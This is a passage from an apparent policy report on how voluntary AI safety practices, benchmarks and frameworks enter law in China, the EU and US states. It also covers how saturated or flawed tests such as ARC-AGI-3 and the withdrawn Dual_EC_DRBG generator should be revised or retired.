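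TC260-003 lists 31 risks, from discrimination and infringement of privacy to content that conflicts with "core socialist values". A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions about these risks and test its model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. Two separate banks contain questions that the model should refuse and questions that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the former and no more than 5 per cent of the latter. The 5 per cent limit prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

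Providers had to submit an assessment that followed the document when they filed, so they could hardly ignore it, even though it was neither a law nor a national standard. In April 2025 China published a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, that kept the same approach of question banks and pass rates. It took effect that November. The T marks it as a recommended standard, but the filing system again gives companies a strong reason to comply.

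Unlike in the other cases, the law came before the technical document, and the committee that wrote the document answers to the same government that enforces the filing rules. This case is therefore weak evidence that industry practice enters law, and better evidence that a regulator can use a quickly produced technical document to try out requirements before fixing them in a national standard.

A pass mark also needs rules about repeated attempts. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 89 per cent of the questions in a very large bank. On a random sample of 1,000 questions, it would reach a 90 per cent pass mark by luck about one time in six. A company that drew five samples would have about a 60 per cent chance of passing at least once. Chinese officials also question each model themselves before approving it, which makes repeated attempts harder to exploit. A government that relied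 on companies' own reports would have to limit attempts or ask for all the results.

### The Cybersecurity Framework over a longer period

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has a longer history. President Obama ordered it in February 2013, and NIST published the first version a year later after a series of public workshops. It organised security work under five headings: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The framework was voluntary for companies, but in 2017 President Trump made it compulsory for federal agencies.

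Ohio passed its safe harbour law in August 2018, four and a half years after the first version of NIST's cybersecurity framework. A group of business and security experts set up by the state's attorney general, Mike DeWine, had proposed the idea. The law gives a company a defence against certain lawsuits over a data breach if it had a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include NIST's, the ISO/IEC 27000 standards and a set of controls from the non-profit Center for Internet Security. The law states that it does not create a minimum standard.

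Utah and Connecticut followed in 2021 and Iowa in 2023. The protection varies by state. Connecticut's law, for example, blocks only punitive damages, the extra sums courts award as punishment. In 2025 Texas passed a version for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. The smallest need only basic measures such as password rules and staff training, while those with 100 or more must follow a full framework such as NIST's. This is a sensible way to adapt general guidance, because a shop with ten employees could not do the same work as a hospital.

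In 2024 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a similar bill because he thought it would encourage companies to do the minimum. His objection would apply equally to a safe harbour for AI developers. A company that already meets the framework gains legal protection without doing anything new, and people harmed by a breach find it harder to win compensation. The spread of these laws shows that legislators and businesses like them, but not that they prevented any breaches.

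### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content, among other things. More companies joined later, but Congress never turned the commitments into law.

Part of the package became compulsory for a while. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but did not finish it. Because the requirement still depended on an executive order, President Trump was able to end it by revoking the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

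The order's computing threshold survived in state law. The order covered any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". California's SB 53 uses the same phrase to define a frontier model, and New York copied it from SB 53. Anyone who looked only at what happened to the commitments would miss this and count them as a failure. The threshold's survival also shows that a number can stay in use after the reasons for choosing it no longer apply. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the definitions based on this threshold still make sense.

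### The cases compared

| Voluntary practice | Law | Carried over | Added or dropped | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, September 2023 | EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Thresholds, safeguards, conditions for proceeding | Added four compulsory risks and outside evaluators | The Commission and independent experts, with industry taking part |
| The same | SB 53, September 2025 | Publication of a framework; "industry best practice" | Added incident reports; left out conditions for halting; dropped audits | Advocacy groups and Anthropic; other companies' lobby groups sought a weaker bill |
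| The same | RAISE Act, December 2025, amended March 2026 | California's findings and ten subjects | Added 72-hour reports and a state office; dropped the ban on unreasonable risk | The bill's sponsors; the governor and industry sought changes |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, January 2023 | Colorado AI Act, May 2024 | The framework's name, as a yardstick and part of a defence | Repealed in May 2026 before it took effect | Its sponsor, who later backed the replacement |
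| NIST Generative AI Profile, July 2024 | Texas AI law, June 2025 | The profile's name, as part of a defence | Dropped most of the duties in the first draft | State legislators |
| TC260-003, February 2024 | Filing practice, then a national standard, April 2025 | Question banks and pass rates | Gained the status of a national standard | The government |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework, February 2014 | Ohio's safe harbour, August 2018 | The framework's name, in a list | Added a defence against lawsuits | The attorney general and business experts |
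| White House commitments, July 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 | Sharing of test results | Revoked in January 2025 | The Biden administration |

Colorado took 16 months to write AI practices into law and Texas took 11, while Ohio took 54 to do the same with the Cybersecurity Framework. Colorado then repealed its act before it applied to anyone. Even so, an agency that publishes AI guidance should assume that a legislature could cite it within a year, perhaps before the agency has learned whether the guidance works.

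### Why these cases overstate the pattern

To learn how often voluntary practices become law, researchers have to start with the practices. If they start with a law and look backwards, they will almost always find an earlier voluntary practice that resembles it, because legislators rarely invent requirements from nothing. The ten biology tests in the count of developers' reports are a small sample of voluntary practices, and none of them appears in the text of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. For a fair count, researchers would list every voluntary code and common test from, say, 2023, and check each year which of them had entered a law.

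Some of the cases in the table are also not independent. New York copied California, the first Texas draft resembled Colorado's act, and several states followed Ohio. These cases show that laws spread between states, but they add little evidence that voluntary practices enter law.

The same people often help shape the rules and write the reports about them. Yoshua Bengio chaired a group that helped draft the EU Code and also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, which describes the move towards legal requirements. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the working group whose recommendations SB 53 put into effect. He also co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a 13-author Carnegie Endowment report on how California is implementing the law. Two of his co-authors, Stephen Clare and Scott Singer, helped to write Bengio's report. The field has few experts, and this overlap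 does not suggest bad faith. But readers should not count these documents as separate opinions when they agree that a practice is sound or influential.

It is also hard to prove that the voluntary practice caused the law. Legislators might have required safety plans anyway, as other industries' regulators do. The best evidence of influence is that California's findings refer directly to the developers' frameworks and Texas's text names NIST's profile. The history of SB 53 adds some support. The governor rejected a bill that went far beyond existing practice, then signed SB 53, which stayed closer to it. SB 53 dropped the audits, which few developers had accepted, but kept the frameworks, which most of the leading ones already had.

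The incident reports and the protection for employees are exceptions to that pattern, since they survived although they were not general practice. If legislators can pass only what companies already do, the companies that write the first voluntary code strongly influence the later law. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the existing frameworks are more useful for improving risk management inside a company than for holding it to account from outside. SB 53 nevertheless uses them to hold companies to account.

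### Whether laws name particular tests

The cases largely support the view that laws mostly adopt procedures and disclosure duties. An agency should therefore worry less about a flawed benchmark entering a statute and more about what companies must report.

| Law or code | What it requires | Pass mark | Named test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluations by suitable methods, with reports to the AI Office | Set by each company | None |
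| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A published framework and summaries of results | Set by each company | None |
| Texas AI law | Nothing, but a NIST profile can support a defence | None | None |
| Ohio's safe harbour | Nothing, but a security framework can support a defence | None | None |
| Chinese national standard | Question banks that cover 31 risks | 90 per cent acceptable answers | None; each company writes its questions |
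| New York City's law on hiring software | A yearly audit that compares selection rates between groups | None | A fixed calculation |
| Virginia's law on face recognition | Results from NIST's evaluation | 98 per cent accuracy | NIST's vendor test |

No law in the table names a test for dangerous capabilities, such as the Virology Capabilities Test. Under SB 53, a developer only has to explain whether and how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Legislators have good reasons not to name such tests, since tests can become too easy for new models within a year or two and publishing the questions could be dangerous.

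The last three rows show that the rule has limits. China fixed the size of the test and the pass mark, but two companies can still reach 90 per cent with questions of very different difficulty, so their scores may not be comparable. New York City fixed the calculation, in which an auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. Virginia went furthest and named a test, NIST's face recognition evaluation. NIST had run it for years, the answers were clearly right or wrong, and a public agency controlled the data. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities lack most of these features today, but an official programme such as NIST's AI Technology Evaluation could in time acquire them. The hypothesis therefore describes what legislators have done with immature tests, and they may act differently once a public agency offers a stable one.

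A common test can also gain legal weight without appearing in a law. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", and to summarise their risk assessments for each new model. A developer that omitted a test all its rivals ran might have to explain why. If the attorney general argued in court that a developer's statements about its safety were misleading, both sides would probably point to common practice, so de facto standards could influence the outcome.

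SB 53 does not define "national standards", so it is unclear whether NIST's draft guide to benchmarks counts as one. A developer could also comply by writing that it considered the guide and decided not to follow it.

### Where an agency can influence the rules

Standards agencies can influence regulation most usefully where legislatures left details for others to decide. New York's new office, for example, can require developers to publish additional information that would improve safety and transparency. A standards agency could propose that the office require every test report to disclose the test's main settings. This would make the best-supported part of existing guidance mandatory without tying the law to a particular test.

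California's Office of Emergency Services may also designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting if it is at least as strict as SB 53. A developer could then choose to follow the guidance instead of the state's reporting rules, and breaking it would violate state law. If NIST wrote such guidance, it would need to set firm requirements with clear deadlines, because advice to "consider reporting promptly" would not qualify and a court could not enforce it.

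Some provisions removed from SB 53 may return. On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. In December, legislators introduced bills that include independent oversight of the leading developers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Somebody will have to define what counts as a competent independent assessment, and an agency that has already worked out requirements for accrediting laboratories could supply much of that definition.

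Congress could still override the states. Newsweek also describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would block for three years any state laws specifically about developing AI models. Nobody had formally introduced the bill when the article appeared. An agency should therefore write its proposals so that a federal regulator could use them as easily as a state one.

The agency should ask every legislature it advises to do three things in any clause that cites its work. The clause should give the document's exact title and say whether later versions apply automatically. It should give companies a fixed period to adapt to a revision. It should also name an official who can suspend the reference if the document turns out to be wrong. Otherwise, people would have to keep following the document until the legislature next meets, which could take almost two years in Texas because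 it holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years.

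## Revising or withdrawing an adopted test

Once a standard, contract or law names a test, people may have to keep running it after its results have stopped being useful. An agency that promotes a test therefore needs a way to notice when the test is failing, and someone with authority to change or withdraw it.

### Signs that a test is failing

| Sign | How it shows in the data | Who is placed to notice |
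|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The best models' scores bunch together near the top | Anyone who collects published scores |
| Leaked answers | Models do much better on old questions than on new ones of equal difficulty | The test's maker, if it kept some questions private; developers, who can search their training data |
| A discovered flaw | Strong models all fail the same questions, or agree on an answer that the key marks as wrong | Subject specialists, and testers who read the transcripts |
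| A changed threat | The scores may look normal, but incident reports and user logs contain harms that the tasks leave out | Developers, police, and health and security agencies |

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are so close that chance could explain the differences and are also near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If scores bunch together at a low level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread them out again.

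Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models divided by the gap's standard error. The index approaches 1 as the gap disappears. They count 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied reached that level.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To keep very large benchmarks from distorting the results, they treat each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions. Suppose the best model scores 90 per cent on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 85. Treating the test as 20 questions gives an index of 0.79, but using all 400 gives 0.01. The researchers sort benchmarks into five categories, and only 18 per cent stayed in the same category when they used the full number of questions, although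 the order of the benchmarks changed little. An agency can use the index to decide which tests to examine first, but it should calculate the ordinary margin of error before it declares a test exhausted.

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43 per cent were already saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those more than five years old. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, though this follows partly from the formula. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test data, too few to draw a firm conclusion.

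OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, the test of software attacks that NIST had used in July 2026 to compare Kimi K3 with other models. Because the test is saturated, it could not show whether the next model to score 100 per cent was equally dangerous or much more so. It would still be useful for small models, where a low score is some evidence that a model cannot carry out such attacks.

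A safety test can also stop affecting decisions while its scores still vary, as the Virology Capabilities Test largely has for Anthropic's strongest models. An agency should therefore ask developers what result would still change their decisions, as well as whether scores have reached the test's ceiling.

Even well-known tests can have many flaws. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, that found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions analysed. The paper also cites a check of SWE-bench, a programming test, in which reviewers discarded 68 per cent of the tasks because of vague instructions, marking that could reject correct solutions, or other faults.

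San Joaquin and colleagues suggest partly retiring a test when its maker can repair the fault, such as leaked questions or a few wrong answers, and fully retiring it when the task no longer matters or the test rests on an outdated assumption. A changed threat will often require a new test, because correcting the old questions won't make them cover a danger that nobody had thought of.

They also argue that developers have little reason to give up a test that makes their models look good, and that a test's makers may defend it to protect their reputations. The incentive can be reversed for tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score is unwelcome and a developer might be glad to call the test saturated and drop it. An agency should check that the replacement is harder and covers the same danger.

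### What test makers know about their own tests

A test's makers may not know whether anyone uses it, even though they seem the obvious people to keep it up to date. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks, four working in industry at the time and one in academia. The interviewees' work covered subjects such as mental health, bias, toxicity and human well-being.

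The participants wanted their benchmarks to measure progress, allow comparisons between models and hold developers to account, but they often had no idea whether this was happening. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but said they "weren't really sure if it was being used" by other developers. Participants in industry based their own safety decisions on internal methods they could keep adapting, such as red-teaming, user logs and feedback, rather than on published benchmarks.

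Only one of the five developers regularly updated a benchmark. He assumed that published questions would soon enter training data, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, citing the cost and the lack of any reward. One had meant to maintain his benchmark but lost the incentive when he heard nothing about its use. Another could not easily get the new data he needed.

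Li and colleagues want standards organisations such as NIST to collect information about how people use benchmarks and pass it to the benchmarks' makers. They also call for companies and academics to agree on the conditions for revising or retiring a benchmark. These could include saturation and a growing difference between the test's prompts and what real users write.

A sample of five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' professional networks and social media, is not enough to show how common these problems are. None of the listed specialities was biological or cyber risk, where a specialist evaluator such as SecureBio has closer contact with the developers that use its tests. But meeting the first request would take an agency very little effort. If it counts the tests in system cards, it already has the information these test makers lack, and could send each of them a yearly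 note listing who used their test, which version they used and with what settings.

### A test exhausted in eight months

ARC-AGI-3, which tests general ability rather than safety, shows how little time an agency may have. It puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments, where the model must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test, people could solve every environment, while the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026.

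Scores rose quickly, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 per cent in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent later that month. GPT-6 reached 99.95 per cent on 2 September, and GPT-6.2 scored 100 per cent on 17 November.

Suppose a formal standard had prescribed ARC-AGI-3 from its launch, and a revision took 36 months, the longest of ISO's usual timetables. The perfect score came eight months after launch, so even if the committee had started the revision on the first day, the standard would have prescribed an uninformative test for 28 months. If the committee had waited for the perfect score before starting, that period would have been 36 months.

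| Time needed to revise | Uninformative months if work starts at launch | Uninformative months if work starts at the perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (for example, a guideline) | 0 | 3 |
| 18 months (a fast ISO project) | 10 | 18 |
| 36 months (a slow ISO project) | 28 | 36 |

Whether ARC-AGI-3 is exhausted depends on the setup. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent and 100 per cent respectively, according to an ARC Prize post quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The standard setup can therefore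 still separate the best models.

The two setups also show how a maintainer comes under pressure. In July OpenAI argued that the standard setup held its model back by discarding the model's reasoning, which OpenAI's own products retain. According to the news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that using the same setup for everyone keeps comparisons fair. By September ARC Prize had decided to publish both scores, clearly labeled. This reasonable compromise took a couple of months and involved no vote. But a large developer had asked for a change that raised its own score, so an agency would want the maintainer of a safety test to publish such requests and its reasons for accepting them.

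For a test of dangerous abilities, the adapted score would usually matter more, because an attacker can use whatever features the product has. A standard that allowed only the simpler setup would last longer but could understate the danger.

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case, and many tests last much longer. An agency cannot know which tests will last, so it should decide how to replace a test before adopting it.

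### Why a suspect algorithm stayed in NIST's guidance

NIST has already had to withdraw a random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, that experts had warned about for years. Encryption software uses such generators to create secret keys, which are safe only if nobody can predict the numbers. Dual_EC_DRBG became one of four options in a NIST standard in 2006, according to iTnews' *NIST formally chops NSA-tainted random number generator*, and leaked documents later suggested that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had written it.

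In 2006 the cryptographers Kristian Gjøsteen in Norway, and Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko in the Netherlands, showed that the generator's output was not quite random. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described a more serious problem, a possible back door. The security writer Bruce Schneier publicised their finding that November and advised people not to use the generator.

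The back door works as follows. The generator uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which it is easy to multiply a point by a number but extremely hard to work out which number somebody used. If the generator's current secret number is s, its output reveals most of the point sQ, and the next secret number comes from sP. Somebody who chose the two points could know a number e such that P = eQ. That person could multiply the revealed point by e:

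e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

The result reveals the next secret number, and therefore everything the generator produces afterwards. The generator omits 16 bits from each output, but an attacker can find them by trying 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, possibilities.

NIST kept Dual_EC_DRBG partly because Shumow and Ferguson did not claim that anybody knew e. The generator was also much slower than the alternatives, so many cryptographers assumed nobody would choose it, although RSA Security had made it the default in a popular software toolkit. NIST also relied on the NSA's expertise. Its guidance allowed users to generate their own points, which was the obvious fix, but federal certification discouraged this by requiring products to use the published ones. Dual_EC_DRBG was still in the document when NIST reissued it in January 2012.

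NIST acted only after news reports in September 2013, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened the generator. That month NIST (2013) strongly recommended that people stop using it and reopened the document for comment until 6 November. In April 2014 NIST removed the generator from the draft, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (Techdirt, *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations*, 2014). NIST published the final revision, Barker and Kelsey's *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators* (2015), in June 2015.

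Six years passed between the back-door warning and NIST's advice to stop, and another 21 months passed before the formal removal. The second delay did less harm because users already had clear advice. An agency can take the same two steps, issuing a warning at once and revising the document afterwards.

NIST also reviewed how it develops cryptographic standards. In 2014 outside experts recommended that it hire more cryptographers and be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST published a description of its process, which included public comment and periodic review of existing documents. These changes address its dependence on the NSA, but regular reviews alone might not have been enough, since the 2012 edition of the standard kept the generator. An agency could also require itself to publish an answer to any credible report of a serious flaw within a fixed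 period, such as 90 days. Under such a rule, NIST would have had to explain in 2007 who had chosen the points and how.

The same dependence could arise in AI testing if an agency adopts secret questions from a vendor or a security service and has no one who can check them.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it achieves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standardise the method and not the questions | New questions need no committee vote | Someone has to write them, keep them private and show how old and new scores compare |
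| An expiry date | The agency has to decide whether to keep the test | A sound test may lapse because reviewers are busy |
| Version numbers | Readers know which test produced a score | Developers have to rerun old models to keep comparisons |
| A named maintainer | Somebody has to answer reports of faults | A salary for as long as the test lasts, and dependence on one organisation |
| A law that cites a dated edition | Duties change only when lawmakers decide | People may have to follow a failed test |
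| A law that cites the current edition | The law keeps up with revisions | An outside body can change people's legal duties |

Standardising the method does most to solve the timing problem. The maintainer can replace leaked or exhausted questions in weeks, then run several models on both sets and compare the scores. If five models average 62 per cent on the old questions and 54 on the new ones, the new set is about eight points harder for models like these. The gap might be different for much stronger models, so the maintainer has to repeat the comparison from time to time. A method can also go out of date, as the dispute over ARC-AGI-3's setup shows.

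An expiry date would have prevented Dual_EC_DRBG from staying in force by default, but someone would still have had to judge the warnings correctly. An expiry date can also come too late. If ARC-AGI-3 had expired a year after its launch, it would have remained in force for four months after the first perfect score. A maintainer can instead decide in advance which results will trigger a change. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ARC Prize did this with its competition on an earlier test, ARC-AGI-2, whose format ended after entrants passed a preset score of 85 per cent. For a safety test, an agency could use both methods, with a review every year or as soon as the top five models' margins of error overlap near the maximum score. Someone would have to keep collecting scores.

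Version numbers are easy to add, and every test should have them. But they help only if people report them and the maintainer changes the number whenever the test changes. Meta's safety framework and Perspective API both changed without a new number, so maintainers also need supervision.

San Joaquin and colleagues propose that agencies also publish lists of retired tests. Each entry would identify the affected version, the reason, the effective date, any alternative and how to interpret old results. Test makers could appeal to a named contact and would get an answer by a set deadline. In an urgent case, an agency could act first and hear the appeal later, much as NIST did in September 2013. In their invented example of an agency notice about SWE-bench, users have six months to switch. Keeping such a list would take staff time and lead to some arguments with test makers, but it would give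 developers and courts one place to check whether a test is still sound.

### Dated and undated references in law

A law's reference to a standard is dated if it names one edition, such as "ISO/IEC 17025:2017", and undated if it means whichever edition is current. Dual_EC_DRBG is a useful case for comparing the two.

If a law had required companies to use a generator approved in NIST's January 2012 document, Dual_EC_DRBG would have remained acceptable until lawmakers amended the law. If the law had instead used an undated reference, citing whichever edition was current, the generator would have lost its approval in June 2015 without legislative action. Neither version of the law would have reflected the September 2013 warning, because NIST issued it in a separate bulletin and left the 2012 edition in force. An undated reference therefore updates the law only when the standards body publishes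 a new edition.

Undated references can also create legal problems, because some American state courts have refused to let legislatures adopt an outside body's future rules in advance. US federal regulations avoid this by incorporating only the specific edition the government approved, so a later edition has no legal force until the agency amends the regulation. That protects companies from unexpected changes, but federal rules can keep citing editions that the standards body replaced years ago.

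A legislature can combine the two approaches by citing a dated edition and letting a regulator adopt a newer one after a short public consultation. It could also let the regulator suspend the reference, immediately if there is a warning like NIST's. The regulator would need staff who understand the tests, and companies would have an official to lobby. To limit that risk, the law could require the regulator to publish its reasons and make each suspension lapse after six months unless the regulator renews it.
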